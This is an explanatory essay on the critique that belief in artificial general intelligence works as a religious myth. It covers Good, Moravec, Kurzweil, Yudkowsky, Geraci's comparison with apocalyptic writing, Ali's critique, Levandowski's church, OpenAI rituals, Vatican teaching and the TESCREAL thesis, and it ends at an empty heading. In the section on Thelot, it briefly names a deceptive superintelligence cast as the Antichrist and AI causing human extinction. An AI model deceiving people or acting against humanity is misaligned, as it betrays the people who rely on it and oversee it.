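# The critique of artificial general intelligence as a religious myth

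## What AGI is and what critics mean by calling it a myth

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical artificial intelligence able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Some who expect it think it will end disease and poverty. Others think it may kill everyone, and many think either could happen, depending on how carefully people build it. Critics think these expectations resemble religious preaching because they involve the coming of a power greater than humanity that will save or destroy the human race, with little time left to prepare.

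*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), an essay published on the website Tech Policy Press on 3 June, gave the critique a slogan by mocking the hope that a "big, possibly benevolent robot god" would save people from themselves. Alex Hanna directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. They recommend an earlier essay by David Golumbia, *The Great White Robot God*, which had already used the image.

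The strength of the critique depends on what critics mean by "AGI", "myth" and "religion", and none of these words has a settled meaning.

### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

The usual baseline definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This defines AGI by performance, so a machine could qualify without consciousness or a humanlike mind if it did the work well enough and with little supervision. OpenAI left open whether physical work counts and who decides when a system meets the definition.

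OpenAI's later statements are less precise. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the economic criterion without adding another measurable one. In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but didn't define the term. Whether this drift shows that the term refers to nothing is a separate dispute.

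Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. It differs from AGI only in degree, but most of the extravagant hopes and fears are about superintelligence. An AGI that just met the charter's definition might amount to an enormous supply of competent office workers, which would disrupt many economies but would not seem godlike. The two ideas are linked by the expectation that AGI would soon surpass the human level. OpenAI described the first AGI as one point on a continuum, and thought that a system able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly.

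The singularity is the predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that no one can forecast how human history will change. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the word, writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that it is as hard to see past the singularity as past a black hole's event horizon. He still makes many predictions about what lies beyond it, on the ground that physicists can reason about black holes without visiting one. People use the word in different senses. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge defines the singularity by superhuman intelligence, so rapid progress without it would not count. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, emphasises the pace of technological change and a merger between people and their machines.

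### A short history of the machine that saves or destroys

The underlying argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965; scholars often date the paper to 1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument does not establish how large each step would be or how long it would take. If each improvement were harder to find than the one before, the process could stall.

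Good described the same machine first as humanity's rescuer and later as its possible destroyer. He began his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building the machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. Barrat obtained the note from Good's former assistant and reports it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

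Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, added the idea that people could move their minds into computers. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, described a robot surgeon that scans a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time, writes a program that imitates the layer, lets the patient test the imitation by pressing a button, and then cuts the tissue away. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. He thought that enough backup copies would make permanent death highly unlikely, and that the descendants of such minds might in time turn the whole universe into a single mind. The idea still has adherents. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host congratulated his guests, all of them AI workers, on being the last generation that would need to think about biological reproduction.

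Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that machines bound by strict rules of conduct would give people a universe "filled with benevolent gods", but he expected competition to favour more capable and more dangerous machines without such rules. He thought the competitive advantage of automation was too great for any law to hold it back. The best outcome he could ask for was that humans would become their own successors and live as long as the universe. The bad outcomes included human extinction, and he thought others might be more frightening. If he was wrong, he expected that hardware would stop improving and no machine would ever "wake up".

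Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045 and promised that "our mortality will be in our own hands". He bases the forecast on more than forty charts of exponential growth in computing. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) attributes it to a more personal motive. Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack at fifty-seven, and Kurzweil is certain that his father will return.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began as an advocate of the singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) called on readers to work for it and, under the heading "Apotheosis", held out the prospect of endless growth for every human being. He has since declared everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete. On his website, he argues that a mind able to rewrite itself will tend to keep its original goals, so the goals of the first such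 mind may determine everyone's future. Hanna and Bender present him as a pessimist, in contrast to Kurzweil. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) said they wanted to make the intelligence explosion go well and were not trying to predict how it would go.

### What "myth" and "religion" mean

In everyday speech, a myth is a false story that many people believe. Heaven (2025) uses the word this way in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, calling the smarter-than-human machine "a dream, unmoored from reality". Scholars of culture more often mean a story that shapes how a group sees the world and acts, whether or not it is true. The American frontier is a myth in this second sense. Settlers did go west, and the story gave generations of Americans an idea of who they were.

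Critics who call AGI an organising myth mean that it guides how people choose careers, spend money and write laws. There is good evidence for this, some of it from believers. Altman concedes that some of OpenAI's actions look odd, such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue, and attributes them to "our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". We shouldn't read too much into this, since railway companies also lay track based on beliefs about the future, but few of them have hoped to transform humanity's prospects. Altman's remark also doesn't show whether the prosperity will come.

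Critics sometimes mix the two meanings of "myth". An essay in The Kenyon Review treats the singularity as valuable mainly for what it expresses about the hopes and anxieties of an age, which is close to calling it an organising story. But the essayist also calls the idea false by saying it is only masquerading as nonfiction. From here on, "myth" means an organising story unless a critic clearly means a false one.

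Definitions of "religion" divide in a similar way. Some scholars define it by content, as a set of beliefs about gods, spirits or the supernatural. The standard example is the Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor, who took belief in spiritual beings as the minimum for a religion. Others define it by function, such as promising salvation, binding a community together or giving people an ultimate purpose. This approach owes much to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who stressed how shared beliefs and rites unite a group.

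Most belief in AGI is not religious in content. It concerns a machine that engineers would build and that must obey the laws of physics. Yudkowsky made the distinction himself in 2000, when he wrote that doing something by pressing a button is technology and doing it by chanting a spell is magic. He also asked any reader who identified the singularity with Armageddon to keep quiet about it.

The line between a superintelligence and a god is less firm than it looks, because a god need not stand outside nature. The Greek gods, for example, had bodies and lived on a mountain. If a god only has to be a vastly superior mind with power over human fate, a superintelligence would qualify, and some of the people who developed the idea have willingly used religious language. In a passage from *Mind Children* that accompanies a review by Rasmus, Moravec described the coming world as "postbiological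 or even supernatural". Kurzweil, asked where God fits in, answered that God stands for unlimited intelligence, beauty and love, and that evolution moves ever closer to this ideal without reaching it. God in this sense did not create the world, and Kurzweil does not suggest praying to it.

If religion is defined by its function, the case for calling belief in AGI a religion is much stronger, at least for certain believers. Moravec and Kurzweil promise escape from death and describe an end toward which the universe is moving. Yudkowsky listed making the community more cohesive among the purposes of his *Principles*. Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019) argues from function that scientists who advocate a future of immortal, uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work" and so compete with the clergy. Geraci has also compared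 these promises in detail with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. The philosopher Émile Torres goes further and speaks of "a new, secular religion". Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* quotes the phrase and objects that Torres treats people who share one of these ideas as though they shared them all.

The objection has some force here. Somebody who thinks AGI likely within ten years, and buys shares accordingly, gets neither salvation nor fellowship from the belief. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it did not expect "an unqualified utopia", which is more guarded than most prophecy, although the same document mentions "boundless upside". A functional definition of religion also easily covers nationalism and communism, and might cover devoted support for a football team. A critic who relies on it can fairly say that belief in AGI does for some people what religion does for others, but has not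 yet distinguished this belief from other strong commitments.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics who call AGI a religious myth may be making any of three claims, and often they make all of them at once:

1. Belief in AGI resembles religion.
2. Belief in AGI is false or unfounded.
3. Talk of AGI serves particular interests.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. A warning of nuclear war resembles the Book of Revelation in several respects, but the threat it describes is real. Chemists were wrong to believe in phlogiston, a substance supposedly released in burning, but their belief was not religious. A vaccine manufacturer profits when the public believes in its vaccine, which may still work well. A belief can also be unfounded without being false, since a person can believe in AGI for bad reasons and turn out to be right.

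These claims also need different kinds of evidence. Scholars establish a resemblance to religion by comparing texts, communities and hopes. Whether belief in AGI is well founded depends on what AI systems can do, how they are improving and whether arguments like Good's hold up. Showing whose interests talk of AGI serves requires tracing investment, lobbying and government decisions.

Critics' different claims are easy to confuse. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan introduced Yudkowsky by comparing him to a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and said he was astonished that smart people believe such preposterous things. The comparison invites readers to dismiss Yudkowsky's views before they have seen his reasons. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a point about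 interests when it argues that the people most vocal about existential risk, the risk that AI might end or permanently cripple humanity, have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That could be true even if the risk is real.

Hanna and Bender make all three claims in one short essay: that "AGI" refers to no particular imminent technology, that the talk about it is mystical and god-like, and that it lets technology magnates avoid accountability while they collect billions in private and public money. They close by advising readers to ask which social or political problems someone wants to paper over when that person speaks of the promise or threat of AGI. Finding such a motive would not show whether AGI can be built.

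## How scholars of religion compare AI prophecy with apocalyptic belief

Robert Geraci made the most detailed case that belief in AGI resembles religion while he was a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College. He compares the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He calls their genre, popular science by people who work on robots and computers, "Apocalyptic AI", and uses the same name for the movement that grew up around it. The term doesn't cover AI research in general, which Geraci thinks doesn't need the genre's promises.

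An apocalypse, in the original sense, is a text in which God or an angel reveals hidden things, often including how history will end. Geraci's examples include 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, which date from the decades after Roman soldiers destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in AD 70. Their writers wanted to know why God had let this happen. They concluded that the present world is spoiled, that God will soon replace it, and that the faithful will live in the new one.

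### Geraci's four-part comparison

Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, listed three marks of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so they can live there in purified bodies. He extended the comparison in a 2010 book with the same main title. In their 2019 summary, Geraci and Robinson put another element before these three: a universe split into good and bad halves.

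Moravec and Kurzweil divide mind from body, and so machines from biology, or software from hardware. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, reads both men as treating the mind as valuable and the body as a hindrance to it. Moravec's imaginary brain surgeon acts on this view. The ancient writers instead divided the present age from a future one. In 4 Ezra, an angel explains that God made "not one world but two", meaning a present age of toil and a future age of reward. Paul comes closer to Moravec when he tells the Corinthians that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, but he expected the dead to rise with bodies of a new kind. The idea of a mind that needs no body is closer to Plato, and this is the loosest of Geraci's four parallels.

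AI prophecy resembles apocalyptic belief more closely in its alienation. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death, and he and Kurzweil both complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thought. Ezra tells his angel that it would be better never to have been born than to suffer without understanding why. But Ezra's grievance is about justice, because his people are ruined while their conquerors prosper. Moravec objects to the limits of biology, not to an injustice, so his future has no last judgement like the one Revelation describes at length.

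Geraci's third element is the coming world. Moravec imagines a "Mind Fire" of computation that spreads across the universe, and Kurzweil imagines the universe "waking up" as its "dumb" matter turns into intelligence. In Revelation, a new heaven and a new earth replace the old ones, and the New Jerusalem comes down from the sky to people who will no longer die or feel pain. The ancient and modern writers agree that the change is close and that nothing can stop it. In the ancient texts God guarantees it, while Kurzweil relies on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, a claim that orderly systems such as human culture must progress exponentially.

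In both apocalyptic belief and AI prophecy, people enter the new world by being transformed. Paul writes that the dead will instantly put on imperishable bodies, and in 2 Baruch the righteous are promised the splendour of angels. Moravec and Kurzweil promise that people will upload their minds, first into robots and later into purely simulated worlds, where Kurzweil thinks "a virtual body will do just fine". They also expect the dead to be brought back by simulating them in enough detail. Because they believe a person is a pattern rather than particular matter, they consider the replica as good as the original.

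Geraci adds that history ends in two stages in both literatures. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the old earth passes away. Moravec expects robots to give people a life of "comfortable tribalism", rather like the Garden of Eden, before minds leave biology behind. The closest ancient parallel may be 4 Ezra, where the Messiah reigns for four hundred years and then dies, along with everyone else alive, before God raises the dead. The parallel carries some weight because few people who hope for a better world expect a temporary paradise that a permanent one then replaces. But forecasts of gradual progress naturally include a middle stage, which makes the similarity less significant.

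Geraci thinks that Western hopes for uploading not only resemble Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief but result from long exposure to it, and he offers Japan as a contrast. In Shinto tradition, sacred power is present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, so a robot can belong to the sacred world without being a means of escape from the body. When Japanese factories introduced their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites for them. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate the emperor's accession, and some people who saw it prayed to it.

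The contrast suggests that engineering alone doesn't determine what people hope for from robots. It is weak evidence that religion explains the difference, because Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion. Geraci admitted in 2010 that scholars had no idea how other traditions, such as India's, might affect robotics. He also conceded that nobody studying ancient Christianity could have predicted the wish to upload minds.

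His evidence for the movement's reach is also uneven. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed these ideas. In a survey he ran, promoted partly by a hobbyists' website, 30 percent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books, but that doesn't show that they believed them. In 2008 the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, and most of its contributors thought a computer equal to the brain was at least centuries away.

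### Noble's longer history, and what Ali says Geraci left out

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that since the Middle Ages Western Christians have treated the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost in Eden and to prepare for the end of history. An important figure in his account is Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit and thought the last was near. Columbus shared Joachim's outlook and believed he had a part to play in freeing Jerusalem. Noble extended this history to nuclear weapons, spaceflight and AI, and argued that enthusiasts for these technologies kept the old longing for transcendence after dropping most of the theology.

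The individual links in a nine-century chain of influence are easier to support than the whole chain. Geraci himself names a more recent influence on Moravec, the science fiction of Arthur C. Clarke and others. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, the scholars of religion J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen adopt Noble's phrase but also point to the Californian counterculture of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and the Esalen Institute, where engineers were often also spiritual seekers. These accounts can all be true, but each added source leaves less for the others to explain, and people can want to live forever without being influenced by Joachim.

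Syed Mustafa Ali, who lectures in computing at the Open University in Britain, uses Noble's history to criticise Geraci's. Noble reported that Joachim saw Saladin, the Muslim ruler who captured Jerusalem in 1187, as an Antichrist. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, Ali (2019) points out that Geraci cites Noble on technology's role in the war against the Antichrist but never says who the Antichrist was supposed to be. Ali thinks the omission matters because European Christians formed their idea of themselves while fighting Muslims, so their hopes for the end included an enemy. Columbus then took this outlook across the Atlantic, where conquest and slavery followed.

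Ali also asks whose body the uploaders want to leave. Geraci describes their goal as a body purified of its humanness, but says almost nothing about skin, where people usually look for race. Ali found only two references to race in the works he consulted. Geraci borrows the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Ali replies that for five centuries Europeans had definite views about which people were subhuman, and that Geraci doesn't pursue this.

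This much of Ali's criticism is fair, and Geraci has more or less accepted it. He and Robinson called it a "powerful remonstrance" that shows how much the field needs critical race theory. In an extract from his later book on India and the United States, published in ThePrint as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, Geraci writes that apocalyptic thinking permeated medieval Europe, especially as Europeans engaged with Muslims.

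Ali also argues more broadly that as people outside the white West won recognition as fully human, the top rank moved up to "transhuman", which preserved the old distance. He connects this with a period he calls White Crisis, in which white people feel that others threaten their dominance, and he suggests that talk of existential risk may be a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping that dominance. His evidence is mainly the makeup of the movement, which he describes as overwhelmingly white, male and Western. He cites a 2017 feature in the British edition of *Wired* on "Earth's Guardians", whose photograph showed six white Europeans. This is a good reason to ask whose future the guardians have in mind, but it doesn't show that their fear of AI comes from fear of other races. Although Ali claims only a contribution, not a cause, he offers no evidence that would let us measure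 it, such as a link between racial anxiety and concern about AI in the same people.

### AGI without uploading, and with extinction

Geraci based his account on books from 1988 to 2005, and the hopes people attach to AGI have changed since then. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it does, and Altman talks about prosperity. Neither requires anyone to leave their body. Without uploading, most of the split between mind and body disappears, and the sense of alienation shrinks to a wish to cure diseases and end poverty, which many people who feel at home in the world share. Of the four parts, the coming new world remains, though it is often rather vague. Moravec's full scheme still has followers, but it no longer describes the typical person who expects AGI.

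Predictions of human extinction also fit the comparison poorly if apocalyptic belief means expecting a better world to replace this one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that superhuman AI would kill everyone if it were built, which would leave nobody to enter a perfected world.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, tries to fit the pessimists in with a longer, six-step pattern: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and utopia. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the time of trials, and a deceptive superintelligence is the Antichrist. The rescuers are the researchers who solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. This last comparison is useful because it shows how much the story flatters a handful of technologists by giving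 them Christ's role in Revelation. But the pattern is too broad. It also fits secular stories, such as Thelot's own example of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second, so it is little help in judging whether a belief is religious.

Thelot also describes the cataclysm in both stories as "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". Most people who warn about extinction disagree. They campaign because they think people can prevent it, and they think any paradise depends on preventing it. Their warnings are closer to Jonah's than to the Book of Revelation. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days; they repented, and God spared it. Biblical scholars often separate prophecy, which warns people so that they will change course, from apocalyptic writing, which reveals a future already fixed. The "if" in Yudkowsky and Soares's title,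 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes their book closer to prophecy, while Kurzweil's charts and predicted date of 2045 have more in common with apocalyptic writing.

Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, offers a simpler link between hope and fear about AI. In "Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism", from the same 2019 symposium as Ali's article, she argues that both are rooted in anxiety. Good and Yudkowsky each first expected AI to rescue humanity and later expected it to cause human extinction. If Singler is right, they changed less than it seems, because the same worry about humanity's future drove them before and after. Her explanation works best for individuals and communities that swing between hope and fear. It is less useful for deciding whether their belief is religious, since people are also anxious about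 secular matters such as pensions.

### A church, a chant and a burning effigy

Some people who build AI have acted in ways that look religious, and one registered a church.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and then Uber, founded the church Way of the Future in 2015, and *Wired* made it widely known in November 2017. It aimed to bring about and worship a godhead based on AI. He told the magazine that this god would not make lightning or hurricanes, but asked what else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. Wendland (2022), in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a talk to a gathering of German Catholics, pointed out that the founders planned both to worship their god and to remind it that they had built it, and expected it to be grateful. Few older religions share this feature. TechCrunch reported in February 2021 that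 Levandowski had closed the church and given its remaining money, about $175,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he told Bloomberg that he was reviving it.

The best-known rituals took place at OpenAI. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at the 2022 holiday party. At a retreat for the company's leaders, he burned a wooden effigy he had commissioned from a local artist to represent an AI with the wrong goals. Also in November 2023, Altman told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's services were only channels for its one real product, "magic intelligence in the sky".

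The strength of this evidence varies by case. Way of the Future was a religion by any definition, but it was tiny and is weak evidence about the thousands of AI engineers who never joined it. Altman's phrase sounds like a description of God, but he was answering a question about products, and software companies have long described their services as being in "the cloud". Chants are common at company events, and Walmart's staff have a well-known cheer. The effigy is harder to explain as team spirit. Sutskever was acting out, in front of the people in charge, a danger he believed in and a promise to defeat it, which is close to what Durkheim thought rites were for. But the people present lived near San Francisco, where Burning Man began, and may not have found burning a wooden figure unusual.

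A few years later, the National Catholic Reporter's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* described that language as increasingly religious, and quoted predictions that ranged from the destruction of humanity to people merging with AI. The investor Peter Thiel, a Christian, goes further and means the Antichrist fairly literally. Scott and Klassen describe his "Antichrist Lectures", which combine Revelation with the ideas of the legal theorist Carl Schmitt and of René Girard, whose lectures Thiel attended as a student at Stanford. According to reports of the lectures in October 2025, Thiel suggested that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wanted to stop science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example. Thelot used Revelation for the opposite side of the argument, identifying the machine as the Antichrist.

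### The charge of idolatry

Geraci uses the word "religious" descriptively, and he credits Moravec and Kurzweil with intellectual honesty about their spiritual aims. Churches that object to belief in AGI, by contrast, think it offers a false god.

*Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, describes AGI as a hypothetical technology in which some scientists and futurists have great hopes. It expresses concern that people who have lost touch with God will turn to AI for meaning. It calls putting something humans have made in God's place idolatry, and warns that AI may tempt people more than older idols did. The psalmist mocked idols that had mouths but could not speak, whereas AI does speak, or seems to. Here the document cites the verse of Revelation in which the image of the beast receives the power of speech. Because people made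 AI and trained it on human writing, the document concludes that "it is not AI that is ultimately deified and worshipped, but humanity itself", which ends up enslaved to its own work.

Under Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, the Church has concentrated on transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) describes transhumanism as a "quest for immanent immortality", meaning endless life within this world instead of with God, and criticizes it as naive and arrogant. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of the highest teaching importance) signed on 15 May 2026, Leo writes that transhumanism and posthumanism form the ideological background in "some centers of technological power". He compares them to an archipelago because they contain separate outlooks that share assumptions about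 technology and the limits of the human condition. Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL thesis makes a similar claim without the theology. Leo objects to any outlook that looks down on human limits and promises a "purely technical form of 'salvation'", because people who treat humanity as something to perfect may come to regard some lives as less worthy and to justify sacrificing them. He also writes that such ideas influence political and economic choices even while they remain speculative, which is what scholars mean by a myth.

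Theologians disagree about intelligent machines. Geraci and Robinson credit Anne Foerst, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the first systematic argument that people would benefit religiously from relationships with such machines. Noreen Herzfeld thought the promises made by advocates of uploading conflict with most of what Christians hope for, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson has criticised the same promises from a Jewish perspective. Leo himself says that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's act of creation.

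The idolatry charge depends on there being a God. An atheist can accept at most a secular version of it, that people are handing their judgement to a thing they made and then treating its power as a fact of nature. The biblical idea of idolatry is broad, so the charge can apply even though hardly anyone outside Levandowski's church worships AI. The letter to the Colossians calls greed idolatry, though greedy people don't usually pray to money. By that standard, an engineer could be guilty of idolatry without feeling religious.

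The charge of idolatry can hold even if AGI is possible, since the Israelites' golden calf was a real object. In a footnote, the Vatican allows that a future AGI might appear truly intelligent but holds that it would still only imitate the functions of a mind. The same document says the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival "demands serious attention", although it considers deliberate misuse by people more pressing. The Church therefore does not infer from the idolatry that the danger is imaginary, which is relevant to secular critics who quote it on idols.

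### Geraci's argument from failed prophecies

In *Engineering Prophecies*, a short 2018 essay, Geraci writes that the connections between robotic and religious prophecy "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies". He reasons that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, so there is little reason to believe the latest ones.

He acknowledges that Kurzweil and Moravec argue from measured progress in computing, which is at least more promising than a dream about the end of the world. But he doubts their forecasts because exponential growth can't continue forever, resources run out, and charts of past progress can't account for surprises. He notes that Kurzweil had gone to Google, where he was leading a team that worked on suggested email replies, which is far from building a godlike machine. Moravec, who had told him by email that he was too busy making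 the future happen to talk about it, was designing warehouse robots.

These reasons would be just as good if the Book of Revelation had never existed. The comparison adds a record of failed predictions, which is stronger evidence against some new predictions than others. Many people have promised that death would soon end, and everyone who set a date that has passed was wrong, which is a reason to doubt new promises of immortality. The record is very little evidence against predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. Anyone able to look back on such predictions will find that they all failed, however dangerous the world has been.

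A forecast that machines will outthink people could be judged against the record of religious prophecies, such as Joachim's, or against the record of earlier forecasts about technology. Many of those technological forecasts failed, but H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel of 1914, three decades before anyone built one. Geraci gives no reason to prefer the religious record except that the forecast resembles prophecy. Whether that resemblance is reason enough is a question of general logic, to which the believers have their own reply.

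In 2018 he thought that Moravec's vision looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. That is still about right for uploading, since nobody has moved a human mind into a computer, but it now looks wrong for intelligent machines. Eight years later Leo XIV, who is no AI enthusiast, wrote that AI systems often surpass human intelligence in speed and computational capacity, and that they develop so quickly that anything one says about them may soon be out of date.

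Geraci's comparison is most useful for predictions that engineering doesn't support. The past improvement of machines is enough to explain why someone expects them to keep improving, without reference to Paul or Ezra. But trends in processor speed don't imply that Kurzweil's father will return or that the universe will wake up. When a technical forecast ends in the resurrection of the dead, it is reasonable to suspect that its author had that conclusion in mind before making the forecast.

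## The claim that AGI believers share one secular religion

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a larger claim than Geraci, who studied a small number of books. They argue that a present-day movement started the race to build AGI, that it descends from eugenics, and that it includes both people who promise a paradise made by machines and people who warn that machines will kill everyone. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works. Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", is a former member of the movement. The two had been discussing their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in public for about a year when the journal *First Monday* published it in April 2024.

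"TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven ideologies. It began as a way to save space, because listing the ties that one person after another had to these ideologies made the paper unmanageable. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event, Torres gives the example of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the singularity, is close to the leading cosmist, has strong ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism.

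### The seven ideologies

The letters follow roughly the order in which the ideologies appeared:

- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to outgrow human limits and eventually become "posthuman".
- Extropianism, the first organised form of transhumanism, dates from the late 1980s and adds a faith in limitless growth and free markets.
- Singularitarianism, which Yudkowsky advocated in 2000, holds that people should help to bring about the singularity.
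- Cosmism, in the modern version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010, looks forward to posthumans who spread through space and re-engineer the universe itself.
- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better, and has little to do with Descartes.
- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to find out how a given amount of money or work can do the most good.
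- Longtermism holds that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks of the present.

The seven movements are not all independent. Torres describes extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said he has never met a cosmist. Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism are the movements with large followings today, and they are also the hardest to derive from the other four.

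Torres worries most about an argument from longtermism. Bostrom has considered a 1 percent chance that the future will hold 10⁵² digital lives, which gives an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. Reducing the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 10²⁰, would be worth 10³⁰ lives, far more than the eight billion people now on Earth. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a June 2023 essay in Truthdig, Torres asks what someone who reasoned this way would rule out.

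Ozy Brennan, the rationalist writer who answered Torres in Asterisk, replies that philosophers in the movement treat such calculations as paradoxes to be solved, and that hardly anyone has reshaped their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. People who worry about AI mostly think the danger is large and only decades away. Brennan is probably right about most of them now. But Gebru remembers an acquaintance coming back from an effective altruism conference more than ten years earlier and giving her almost exactly the argument from tiny probabilities. That argument did circulate as a reason to act, at least while most AI researchers thought superintelligence was too remote to discuss.

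### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres begin their history with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He wanted to improve the human stock by getting people with desirable traits to have more children and others to have fewer. From 1909 until 1979, California acted on the idea by sterilising people it considered unfit. A second wave of eugenics followed once genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation, by changing their bodies instead of controlling who had children. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper under the same title, Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres see the seven ideologies as examples of this second wave.

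The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. In 1957 he popularised the word "transhumanism", declaring that "the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself", and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres sees Huxley's step from eugenics to transhumanism as natural, because someone who hopes to breed the best possible humans may well ask why the improvement should stop at humans.

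According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a digest of the paper, the first book on AGI was published in 2007, edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had suggested the term. Goertzel's aim was "transhuman AGI", a mind that would go beyond humanity as transhumanists wanted people to. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected to find a roundabout connection between AGI and eugenics and was surprised to find a direct one.

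From this history, Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers give up on a machine that does everything and build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. An engineer who makes a tool for detecting crop disease can specify what it must do, test it in the conditions where farmers will use it, and say when they should not rely on it. Nobody can write such a specification for a machine meant to do any task in any circumstances. Globaia's example is Galactica, which Meta advertised as able to summarise papers and solve maths problems, among other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had made it produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

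This is the most practical part of the paper, and it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. The natural reply is that a company can test a general model separately for each job and refuse to sell it for the jobs where it fails. That works for a hospital that buys a model to transcribe notes, but much less well for a public chatbot, whose users will give it jobs that testers didn't think of.

### Heaven, resurrection and a God that people build

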